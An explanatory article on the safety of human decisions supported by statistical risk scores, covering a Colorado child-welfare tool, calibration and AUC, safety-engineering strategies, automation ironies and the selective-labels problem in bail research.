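# Human decisions based on machine-learning predictions about people: what makes them unsafe and how to make them safer

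## What a prediction-supported decision is and what safety means for it

A prediction-supported decision is a decision that one person makes about another after seeing a statistical forecast. A judge setting bail may see an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss the court date, a doctor how likely a tumour is to be malignant, and a lender how likely an applicant is to default. The forecast is usually a risk score, a number that gives a model's estimate of how likely an outcome is for one person. Such tools are called decision support because they provide a prediction or recommendation but leave the final choice to a person, the decision maker. Most of the consequences fall on the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

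### One report about one child

In a large Colorado county, social workers meet in teams of about five each weekday morning to review reports to the child-protection hotline. They have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to each family. They investigate about 30% of reports, and a family they don't investigate often never learns that anyone reported it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed these teams as they used a risk score, and described their work in enough detail to trace a decision from start to finish.

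Researchers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics took about 500,000 records of children reported between 2010 and 2014, each showing whether the authorities placed the child in foster care within two years. They fitted a logistic regression to these records, a model that turns a weighted sum of facts about a household into a probability of placement. The candidate inputs were several hundred facts, excluding race, ethnicity and disability. Most of the predictive power came from the household's earlier dealings with child protection. The model does not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers that compute the score.

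The team first hears the allegation read aloud. Then someone, typically the supervisor, opens the tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displays the household's highest score most prominently. A corner of the screen shows the matching probability of removal: under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15, and 48% for a 20. The workers knew that the probability rises steeply near the top of the scale, but they seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

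The team then considers the score alongside the caller's report and discusses the case until everyone agrees. State law decides some cases regardless of the score. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the child has no history, and a long history does not justify one if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but attended to very high and very low ones.

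The action comes next (an investigator visits, or nobody does), followed by the outcome for the child and a new record. The next team will read that record, and developers may use it to build the next model. The chain has seven steps: past records, model, displayed score, human judgement, action, outcome and new record. It can work well. Children fared better when workers had access to a score in two randomized trials, the Colorado trial and one by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. But a mistake can enter at any step, and a good model protects against only some of these mistakes.

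### Reading a score

A trained classifier is a rule, fitted to past cases, that sorts new cases into classes such as "removed within two years" and "not removed". Most classifiers first produce a probability, and a threshold then turns it into a class. As an invented example, suppose a tool scores 1,000 children and assigns each child one of three probabilities.

| Predicted probability | Children | Later removed | Not removed |
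|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 480 |

This tool is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the children scored 40%, 40% have the outcome. The simplest reading of one person's probability is likewise the rate of the outcome among people whose records the model treats as the same.

If the agency flags every child scored 40%, it flags 100 children. The authorities later remove 40 of them, and the other 60 are false positives. Another 60 children who scored below the threshold are also removed, and these are false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 10% reduces false negatives to 20 but raises false positives to 420. No statistic can settle which threshold is better. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, calls the choice normative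 rather than empirical. It also warns against plain accuracy, the share of correct classifications. The invented numbers here show why, since flagging at 40% is right for 880 children in 1,000, while never flagging anyone is right for 900.

Ranking accuracy, or AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one removed child and one child not removed, in which the removed child has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Here there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. The removed child scores higher in 52,800 of them and ties in 26,400, so the AUC is (52,800 + 13,200) / 90,000, or about 0.73. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Colorado model reached 0.76.

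A model can have a good AUC and still give useless probabilities, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks people by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery. They add that no AUC value shows that a model is useful, since the AUC does not account for how harmful each kind of error is. For the tumour model, clinicians often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one needed to treat a malignant tumour.

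### Risk, uncertainty and harm

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) takes a definition of safety from general safety engineering, chiefly from *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008), and applies it to learned models. The definition has three parts.

Harm is an unwanted outcome that passes some threshold of severity for people. A bad film recommendation, an example from a talk by Varshney, probably does not pass it. Leaving a child with an abuser does, and needlessly removing a child from home may too. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain, and it leaves the probabilities unknown or only partly known. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if we had all the relevant knowledge available. Safety means reducing both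 the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes.

A definition of safety should cover uncertainty as well as risk, because an estimate of risk may itself be wrong. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with convincing plans for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and can hardly correct for its own possible error. A risk score has the same limitation, so the 14% on the screen doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong about this kind of family.

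Some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probability can express every kind of doubt. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention this view but keep the distinction without much argument. A practical reason to keep it here is that a prediction of 14% based on thousands of similar families looks the same on the screen as one that is close to a guess, but the guess is a reason to find out more before acting.

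### What the average loss leaves out

Standard machine learning deals with the risk half of the definition, and does so through an average. Write $X$ for the recorded facts about a person, $Y$ for the outcome (1 if the child is removed, 0 if not) and $h$ for the model. A loss function $L$ puts a number on the gap between prediction and outcome. With squared error, a prediction of 0.14 costs about 0.74 if the child is removed and about 0.02 if not. Developers would like to minimise the expected loss over everyone the tool will meet,

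$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)] = \int\!\!\int L(h(x),y)\, f(x,y)\, dy\, dx,$$

where $f$ describes how often each combination of facts and outcome occurs. Nobody knows $f$. So developers take $m$ past cases and minimise the average loss over those, the empirical loss:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i).$$

With enough cases from the right population, $R^{emp}_m$ comes close to $R$. Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why this is not enough for safety.

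The past cases may come from the wrong population. Varshney worked on a model to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. A few of its predictive features reflected contracts that required the staff of companies IBM had acquired to stay for a fixed period, a pattern that would not continue. The team noticed only because it had insisted on a model made of readable rules. In Colorado, the records of past cases ended in 2014, and the trial began in late 2020. Grimon and Mills tested the score against hospital data that the developers never had. Among children whose scores the workers could not see, those with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. This is good evidence that the score still ranked children by risk, but it doesn't show whether a predicted risk of 14% still matched an actual rate of 14%.

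Past cases may also come from the right population but include almost nobody like the person being assessed. The IBM data held one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and no one similar. For such a person, the prediction depends on the model's mathematical form and the assumptions built into it. Fifty unusual families among 500,000 records carry one ten-thousandth of the weight in the empirical loss, so a model could be badly wrong about all fifty with hardly any effect on its average error.

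The number of cases a model is used on also matters, because an average error rate describes the long run, and a single clinic or team may never handle enough cases to get there. If a tool errs in 10% of cases, its error rate over a million cases will be very near 10%, but over 20 cases there is about a 13% chance that it errs at least four times, which is at least double the expected rate. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, concludes that for a diagnostic model meant for a handful of patients, the largest error matters more than the average one. This is ordinary chance with known odds, so it doesn't fit well under epistemic uncertainty, but the concern is still valid because a decision subject typically encounters the tool only once.

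Finally, the loss is an abstract distance between numbers, and people affected by a decision would measure it differently. Varshney and Alemzadeh studied solar-panel loans to poor households in rural India. An applicant wants approval whatever the model predicts, the lender wants approval only for those likely to repay, and society wants no discrimination. Adding the applicant's surname raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points, but surnames in that region indicate religion and caste, so the model became worse by society's measure even though it improved on the usual loss.

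### Why agencies adopted statistical prediction

Because an average leaves out so much, the case for these tools has always rested on a comparison with unaided experts, who forecast no better and often worse. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic statement of this case in a 1954 book, which *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) re-examines.

Meehl's earliest example was a parole study from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and added them up. Of 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared his score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists and 86% for the score. Predictions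 that he would violate it were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the score. The score thus only roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction, though it classified every man and the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Later, larger reviews also found that mechanical rules tended to do as well as clinicians or better. A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in under 6%.

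Recht thinks this result follows almost by definition from how Meehl set up the contest. The possible outcomes are few, the data are machine-readable, expert and rule have the same data, and a score averaged over many cases decides the winner. Group people by their data $x$. Let $n_x$ be the number in a group, $N$ the total, $q_x$ the share with the outcome, and $S(p,y)$ the penalty for forecasting $p$ when $y$ happens. The average penalty is

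$$S_{avg} = \sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{N}\,\bigl\{q_x\, S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\, S(p(x),0)\bigr\}.$$

The expression in braces depends on outcomes only through the rate $q_x$, so the best forecast is a function of that rate. Under squared error, it is the rate itself. In the invented table, forecasting 0.40 for each child in the top group gives an average squared error of 0.24, and any other number gives a larger error. An expert with the same data can at best match a rule that uses these rates.

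Meehl proposed letting clinicians overrule a statistical table when they spot something it misses, and then counting how often these exceptions prove right. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg.

Meehl's result depends heavily on two of its conditions. First, the formula identifies the best rule in hindsight, but a real rule must use rates from earlier people, who may not be representative. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades though they lose their validity within years. Second, the proof requires equal information. The Colorado workers had heard the allegation, which the model had no access to, so Meehl's result doesn't show whether the workers or the model would have judged those families better. Recht also worries that heavy reliance on rules can erode decision-makers' expertise and that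 it removes their discretion to weigh benefits that no score records.

Prediction tools in criminal justice have changed less since Burgess than talk of artificial intelligence suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most deployed instruments appear to rest on older statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts consult before trial, adds up nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers, and attempts to reconstruct the commercial tool COMPAS suggest that it computes a similar weighted sum. They could identify only one instrument built with more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. One review they cite put the AUC of six pretrial instruments between 0.64 and 0.73. Very few validation studies report calibration, so a judge who reads "20%" often has no published evidence that the predicted outcome occurs for about 20% of people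 given that estimate.

People are starting to use language models for the same work. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had several models rank homeless households in St. Louis by need. The rankings changed from run to run and from model to model, and they differed from those of the point systems in use there. They also predicted caseworkers' choices worse than the point systems did, which were already poor at it. To protect the data, the researchers used only models they could run locally in 2025, so stronger current models might be more consistent. Language models can also write the code for a predictive model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk models and checked whether the code accounted for the effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes. Without a hint, the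 five newest models accounted for this effect in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. They nearly always did so when the prompt described the intervention and the intended use.

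## How deciding about people differs from controlling a machine

The definition of safety used so far comes from general engineering, where the usual examples are bridges, boilers and trains. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply it both to decision support and to cyber-physical systems such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, in which software monitors and controls physical equipment. Both kinds of system can badly hurt people, but they differ in ways that affect which engineering safeguards work.

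| Feature | Self-driving car or surgical robot | Bail or loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | Too many to list | A handful |
| Time to act | Often milliseconds or seconds | Minutes to weeks |
| Feedback | Mostly fast and visible | Slow, and only for the option chosen |
| Simulation | Workable for known hazards | Little basis for one |
| Who bears the harm | Passengers, patients, bystanders | The decision subject, sometimes a victim or lender |
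| Agreement on what counts as harm | Broad | Often disputed |
| Response | Tissue and traffic move | People appeal and change their behaviour |

A surgical robot has to cope with moving tissue, surgeons' varying habits and faults in its own instruments. Varshney and Alemzadeh think it nearly impossible to list every possible outcome, let alone ask people how bad each would be. Alemzadeh and others instead analysed 14 years of adverse-event reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Waymo's driverless taxis also kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for as they spread to 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

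*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists four options for a bail judge: release without conditions, release with conditions, money bail and detention. The list is short partly because each option covers a wide range of measures. Supervised release, for example, means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, but in a pilot in Queens, New York, it meant counsellors and social services.

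Feedback on mistakes differs even more. Anyone could see that Waymo's cars had made a mistake when they drove past closed ramps into construction sites. People reported it, and a recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles followed (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). But a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come to court, so a needless detention produces no incident to report.

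Engineers can also simulate failures. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest feeding a simulated robot noisy sensor readings or a novice surgeon's wrong commands. Even for machines, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, as Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and flight decks. The developer of a bail tool can run it on old cases to see what it would have recommended, but simulating what would have happened next requires knowing how each defendant would have behaved under a decision that nobody made.

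Who bears the harm distinguishes the two kinds of system less clearly, since a surgical patient also lives with the results of someone else's work. But nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad, whereas the parties to a loan, as in the Indian solar-panel case, can disagree about whether an approval was a good result. The number of crashes people tolerate does vary. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year but only tens in commercial aviation.

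People also react to decisions about them. In the systems Liu and colleagues study, decision makers can act, while decision subjects can only respond, appeal or contest. A loan applicant who learns which information a lender's model uses may change their answers on the form. People adapt to machines too. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. But unlike those drivers, a loan applicant can gain by giving misleading information, because looking creditworthy helps them get the loan.

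### The missing safe default

Many machines can be put into a fairly harmless state whenever something seems wrong. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes a typical protection system, in which a sensor detects that a machine is running too fast or a chemical plant is too hot, and a controller cuts the motor's power or opens a relief valve. A dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep. A needless stop wastes some time but does little harm, so engineers can set the mechanism to trigger at slight signs of trouble.

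A bail judge has no option that is always safe. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) estimates the effects of detention by using the fact that some defendants happen to get stricter bail judges than others. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and there was suggestive evidence that it reduced later employment in the formal sector. It also reduced missed court dates and crime before trial. Detaining someone who would have returned to court without offending therefore harms the defendant, and releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime harms a victim. In lending, too, either decision can do harm. Refusing a reliable borrower denies them whatever the loan would have bought, while lending to someone who cannot repay leaves a household in debt and the lender with a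 loss.

Delaying the decision can also do harm. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) studied applicants for American disability insurance. Applicants the agency first rejected spent an average of more than 15 additional months appealing, and the time out of work itself lowered their later employment.

The law has a default for bail. Defendants are presumed innocent, and under guidance that Liu and colleagues cite, judges should set the least restrictive conditions that reasonably assure court appearance and public safety. This default is sensible, but it settles who should bear the harm of an error when the judge is unsure, whereas stopping a train usually causes nobody serious harm.

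Stopping a machine isn't always safe either. An aircraft in the air has to be kept flying, as Bainbridge notes. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a backlog of requests left cars waiting, which added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, complained in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* of driverless cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters.

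So the difference is partly one of degree. But Waymo could give its cars information about power cuts so that they hesitate less, whereas no similar update would make detention harmless to someone who should have been released.

### Taking over and deciding

The person's job also differs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from those on the loop, who monitor and step in for exceptions, and those over the loop, who set objectives and review overall results. A control-room operator is on the loop. Waymo's remote staff are nearly so, except that the car calls them. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), they send advice rather than take the wheel, and the car then typically proceeds. A judge or caseworker is in the loop for every case, including the easy ones.

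The judge or caseworker also often has information that the model lacks, as the Colorado teams did when they heard the allegation. Varshney (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, represents this with two sets of facts, $X_1$ seen by the machine and $X_2$ seen by the person. He assumes that the two are independent once the outcome $Y$ is fixed. Bayes' rule then shows how an ideal decision maker would combine them:

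$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid X_1,X_2)}{P(Y=0\mid X_1,X_2)}=\frac{P(Y=1\mid X_1)}{P(Y=0\mid X_1)}\times\frac{P(X_2\mid Y=1)}{P(X_2\mid Y=0)}.$$

Suppose the model puts a child's chance of removal at 14%, which is odds of about 0.16. If callers make this kind of allegation three times as often about children who are later removed as about other children, the odds rise to about 0.49, or a probability of 33%. Both probabilities are right given the information used for each, so a worker who moves from 14% to 33% hasn't found an error in the model. However, the calculation relies on a strong assumption that the allegation and the score provide independent evidence. If the caller mostly described the family's long history, which the score already includes, the calculation counts that history twice.

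Bainbridge's paper is about the other job, watching a process that normally runs itself. Designers automate because operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these is monitoring, which people do badly. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Another is taking over when something unusual goes wrong. This requires more skill than normal, but operators' skills fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same problem with current AI agents, where reliable human intervention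 becomes harder as the system becomes more capable.

Only some of this applies to decisions about people. The vigilance results apply weakly to a caseworker, because she has a new family to discuss every few minutes. They apply better where the job has been reduced to approving recommendations that are almost always accepted. Plant managers tried to keep operators alert by having them log readings, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People required to sign under a risk score could likewise sign without noticing the score.

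Bainbridge's argument about checking carries over more fully. The company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asked the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check it. A judge told to overrule a score whenever it seems wrong faces the same difficulty if the judge has only the facts that went into the score. Having other relevant facts makes the task possible, though still not easy.

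People who decide about others may find it harder to build skill than plant operators do. Bainbridge holds that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Manual operators often see the effect of an action within seconds, but a bail judge may wait months and, with or without a tool, never sees what the other option would have led to. The judge does have more time to decide. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, which suggests that staff use their judgement less well when an agency allows them only minutes per case. Advice from a tool can add to that time pressure. In one study she cites, operators performed worse with computer assistance because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

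### Four engineering strategies

Möller and Hansson sorted 24 principles from safety engineering into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh found a counterpart for each group in machine learning. All four help with decisions about people, but each has a limitation that arises less often when controlling machines.

**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of containing it, as when an airship carries helium rather than hydrogen. For a predictive model, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend rules that people can read and inputs that are causally related to the outcome. They don't count an explanation added afterwards to a complex model, because it isn't the rule that produces the predictions. Varshney's slides show a rule for home-equity credit that won a competition. Applicants qualify if they have at least 23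 satisfactory credit accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70 and a revolving debt burden of at most 63%. With fewer accounts, they need an estimate of at least 76, but their burden may reach 78%. A loan officer can ask whether it makes sense to allow applicants with fewer accounts a higher debt burden, but can't see how the external risk estimate was produced, since it comes from another model.

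Removing an input may also fail to remove its influence. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that dropping surnames from the Indian loan model does not ensure fairness, since other inputs may correlate with religion and caste. Part of the hazard in a bail decision is the power to detain, which a more readable model does not reduce. To remove that hazard, legislators would have to rule out detention, for instance for minor charges.

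**Safety reserves** make a structure stronger than it should need to be. With a safety factor of 2, a bridge can carry twice the greatest load that engineers expect. The counterpart in machine learning is a model chosen for its worst case. Let $\theta$ stand for something the developer doesn't know, such as which population the tool will meet. Let $R(h,\theta)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ if $\theta$ is true, and $R^*(\theta)$ the loss of the best model for that case. The developer picks the $h$ that minimises

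$$\max_{\theta}\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}.$$

A value of 1.2 means that the loss is never more than 20% above the best achievable, whichever listed possibility is true. Hansson explains that engineers also want safety factors to cover failure mechanisms nobody has thought of, and extra steel helps against many of them. The formula, however, covers only the possibilities the developer listed.

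A reserve in a decision threshold has a different problem, because it protects some people by harming others. If an agency lowers its threshold to miss fewer children in danger, more families face a needless investigation. Varshney and Alemzadeh also propose a reserve for fairness, which requires that the expected harm to a protected group be at most 5/4 of the harm to others. If the rates of harm are 10% for the protected group and 6% for others, a developer can meet this limit by cutting the protected group's rate to 7.5%, but also by raising the others' rate to 8%, which helps nobody.

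**Safe fail** means that a system stays safe when it stops doing its job. In machine learning this is the reject option, under which the tool gives no prediction for a case it can't handle and leaves it to a person. In a control room, the operator might then shut the machine down, but here the person still has to detain or release somebody, without a score. The failure also has to be noticed first. Bainbridge says automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is out of control. Risk scores tend to fail quietly, because a score that is little better than a guess looks like any other unless someone has built a check for unfamiliar families.

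**Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the core design, such as training, audits and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh add software that warns inexperienced developers about common mistakes, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect. They note that open code is not enough, because the data shape a model's behaviour as much as the code does. But an agency can hardly publish its child-protection records. The most common safeguard is to require that a person oversee the tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a survey by Green of 41 government policies that require such oversight. Green concluded that people are largely unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies can legitimise flawed systems while providing a false sense of security.

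Another of Hansson's principles is a chain of independent barriers. Swedish engineers plan to put nuclear waste in a copper canister, surround it with clay and bury it in deep rock, so that if one layer fails for an unknown reason, the others still hold. A score, a judge and a court of appeal are independent barriers only to the extent that their mistakes have different causes, and a wrong entry in the case file can make all three wrong.

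### Whether the harms are obvious and immediate

Varshney and Alemzadeh write that in many decisions about people, it is often obvious which outcomes are unwanted, and people feel the effects in near-real time. Both claims, if true, would give decision support an advantage over machine control.

The first claim is right about the outcomes that agencies record. People know that an abused child, a missed court date or an unpaid loan is bad without searching 14 years of incident reports. The claim is much weaker for the effects of the action taken. The rise in guilty pleas among detained defendants became measurable only when researchers linked court records to the chance of getting a strict judge. The recorded outcome can also be ambiguous. The Colorado model predicts removal from home, which can protect one child and needlessly harm another. Varshney's IBM model counted resignation as an unwanted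 outcome, as the employer did, but an employee leaving for a better job would not. Varshney and Alemzadeh partly concede this when they write that losses depend on whose perspective the developer adopts.

The first effect of a decision about a person is often immediate, but evidence about whether the decision was right arrives late or not at all. A detained defendant is in jail the same night, and a child left with an abuser is in danger at once. The defendant's conviction and any lost work come later, and a loan may take years to go bad. Some people, like the Colorado families whom nobody investigated, never learn that anyone made a decision about them. An agency that waits for complaints will hear mostly about immediate effects.

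Varshney and Alemzadeh use immediacy to decide which harms count as safety issues. They exclude an advertising system that shows someone a lower-paid job instead of a better one, on the grounds that any damage to the person's life is delayed and hypothetical. Applied consistently, this test would also exclude the loss of employment after a needless detention, which is delayed and uncertain for any one defendant. Severity seems the better criterion. Using it alone would mean treating some job advertisements as a safety issue too, at least where evidence shows that they lower people's earnings.

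## What past records leave out

Court records don't show whether a detained defendant would have returned to court if released, so a model trained on them can't learn this. Similarly, lenders see defaults only among applicants they approved. In both cases, the outcome is recorded only for people who received a certain decision. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists the same gap in medical diagnosis, hiring, education and tax audits.

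### A warning sign that nobody writes down

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, so any model must give them all the same score. Half of them show a warning sign in the courtroom that only the judge sees. If released, 40% of the people with the sign would reoffend, as would 10% of the others. That is 200 + 50 = 250 people, or 25% of the group.

The judge releases all 500 people without the sign and 100 of those with it. Of these 600, 90 reoffend (50 without the sign and 40 with it), so the recorded rate is 15%, and a model trained on these records gives everyone a score of 15%. That figure is right for the mix of people this judge releases. But if the court starts releasing all 1,000 based on the score, it will expect 150 people to reoffend, and 250 will.

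Write $R=1$ for release and $R=0$ for detention. The true rate is a weighted average of two groups:

$$P(Y{=}1\mid X)=P(R{=}1\mid X)\,P(Y{=}1\mid X,R{=}1)+P(R{=}0\mid X)\,P(Y{=}1\mid X,R{=}0).$$

In the example, this is 0.25 = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.40. The records provide every number on the right except 0.40, the rate among detained people, and adding a million more defendants to the records would not provide it.

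The usual test of a model doesn't reveal this problem. Developers compare predictions with outcomes in past cases they had set aside, but those cases also have outcomes only for released people, so the 15% looks perfectly calibrated. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, call this way of testing common but potentially invalid. It can also hide unfairness. In a lending study they cite, differences between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

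Keeping a judge who sees the warning sign only partly solves this. The sign is twice as common among people who would reoffend (200 of 250) as among people who would not (300 of 750). A judge who starts from the true rate of 25% and doubles the odds for someone with the sign gets 40%, which is correct. Doubling the odds from the model's 15% gives only 26%, because earlier judges had already used the sign to decide whom to release, which lowered the model's score for everyone.

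The error is larger when judges make better use of information that only they have. If the judge had ignored the sign and released 600 people at random, about 25% of them would have reoffended, and the model's prediction would have been correct.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

The simplest repair is to assign each detained person the outcome rate of released people with the same record. In the example, that rate is 15%, but the true rate for the 400 detained people is 40%. Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples typically give more weight to underrepresented kinds of people. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that these corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the judge saw. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no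 released people of that kind to give more weight to. The paper proposes using experts' decisions in place of the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree, which helps only when those experts are right.

Another approach is to calculate the lowest and highest possible reoffending rates. If none of the 400 detained people would have reoffended, the overall rate is 90 in 1,000, or 9%. If all of them would have, it is 49%. This range requires no assumptions, but it is too wide to be very useful.

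Records from a more lenient judge can narrow the range. Suppose a second judge hears a similar group of 1,000 and releases 900, including 400 with the sign. Of those released, 50 + 160 = 210 reoffend, and only 100 outcomes are missing, so the true rate lies between 21% and 31%. Since the two groups are alike, the same range holds for the first judge's defendants, so between 120 and 220 of the 400 people the first judge detained would have reoffended, or 30% to 55%. This works only if the two judges hear similar cases, which is roughly true in many courts because the judge a defendant gets depends on who is working that day.

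In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences in leniency to build an evaluation method called contraction, which they tried on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The researcher starts with the people released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes are known, and removes those the model scores as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researcher can then compare the failure rate among those who remain with the stricter judge's. Because the method only adds detentions, it doesn't require guessing what a detained person would have done if released.

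*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known application. It used records of 758,027 defendants who came before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The paper's model predicted this risk from the current charge, criminal record and age, using a large set of small decision trees. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those they released from this group missed court.

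Judges might have known this and released them anyway, because they thought jailing them would do more harm. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into fifths by leniency. The second most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth did. If these judges only had a lower tolerance for risk, the extra people they jailed would all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. Jailing them cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number of extra people, starting with those predicted to be riskiest, would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%.

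This comparison depends on people with the same score being equally risky on average, whether a lenient or a strict judge released them. If the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting unrecorded warning signs, the model would get credit for their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people the most lenient judges had released. It predicted outcomes about equally well for people released by stricter judges, which is reassuring.

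The larger and more widely quoted figures from Kleinberg and colleagues depend on more assumptions. They estimate that letting the model rank everyone would cut missed court dates by about 25% at the same release rate, or cut detention by about 42% with no more missed dates. But this policy releases some people whom judges had jailed, so their outcomes had to be estimated from those of similar defendants who were released. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that judges see but the data omit. If judges never release young people with the tattoo, the estimated rate of missed court dates for young people is too low. As a check, they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges had jailed would have missed court. The policy then kept 58% of the reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the reduction in detention. Hidden information could therefore explain much but not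 all of the estimated benefit, at least if judges followed the ranking completely, as the simulation also assumes.

They also trained a model to imitate the judges' release decisions. Ranking defendants by this model's predictions gave better results than the judges' own decisions, even though the model had no data on what the judges saw in the courtroom. This suggests that the unrecorded details mostly added noise to the judges' decisions. If so, selective labels would distort predictions less than the worked example implies. But this evidence comes from one city, and a tool used elsewhere may replace people who use such details well.

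### Mistakes or different priorities

A judge who departs from a model may want something different. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that without further assumptions, no pattern of decisions can prove that a judge predicts badly. A judge who cares about every detail of a defendant's life, or who has good enough private information, could have reasons for any pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by implicitly assuming that all judges have the same priorities and private information, and that their priorities do not depend on who the defendant is.

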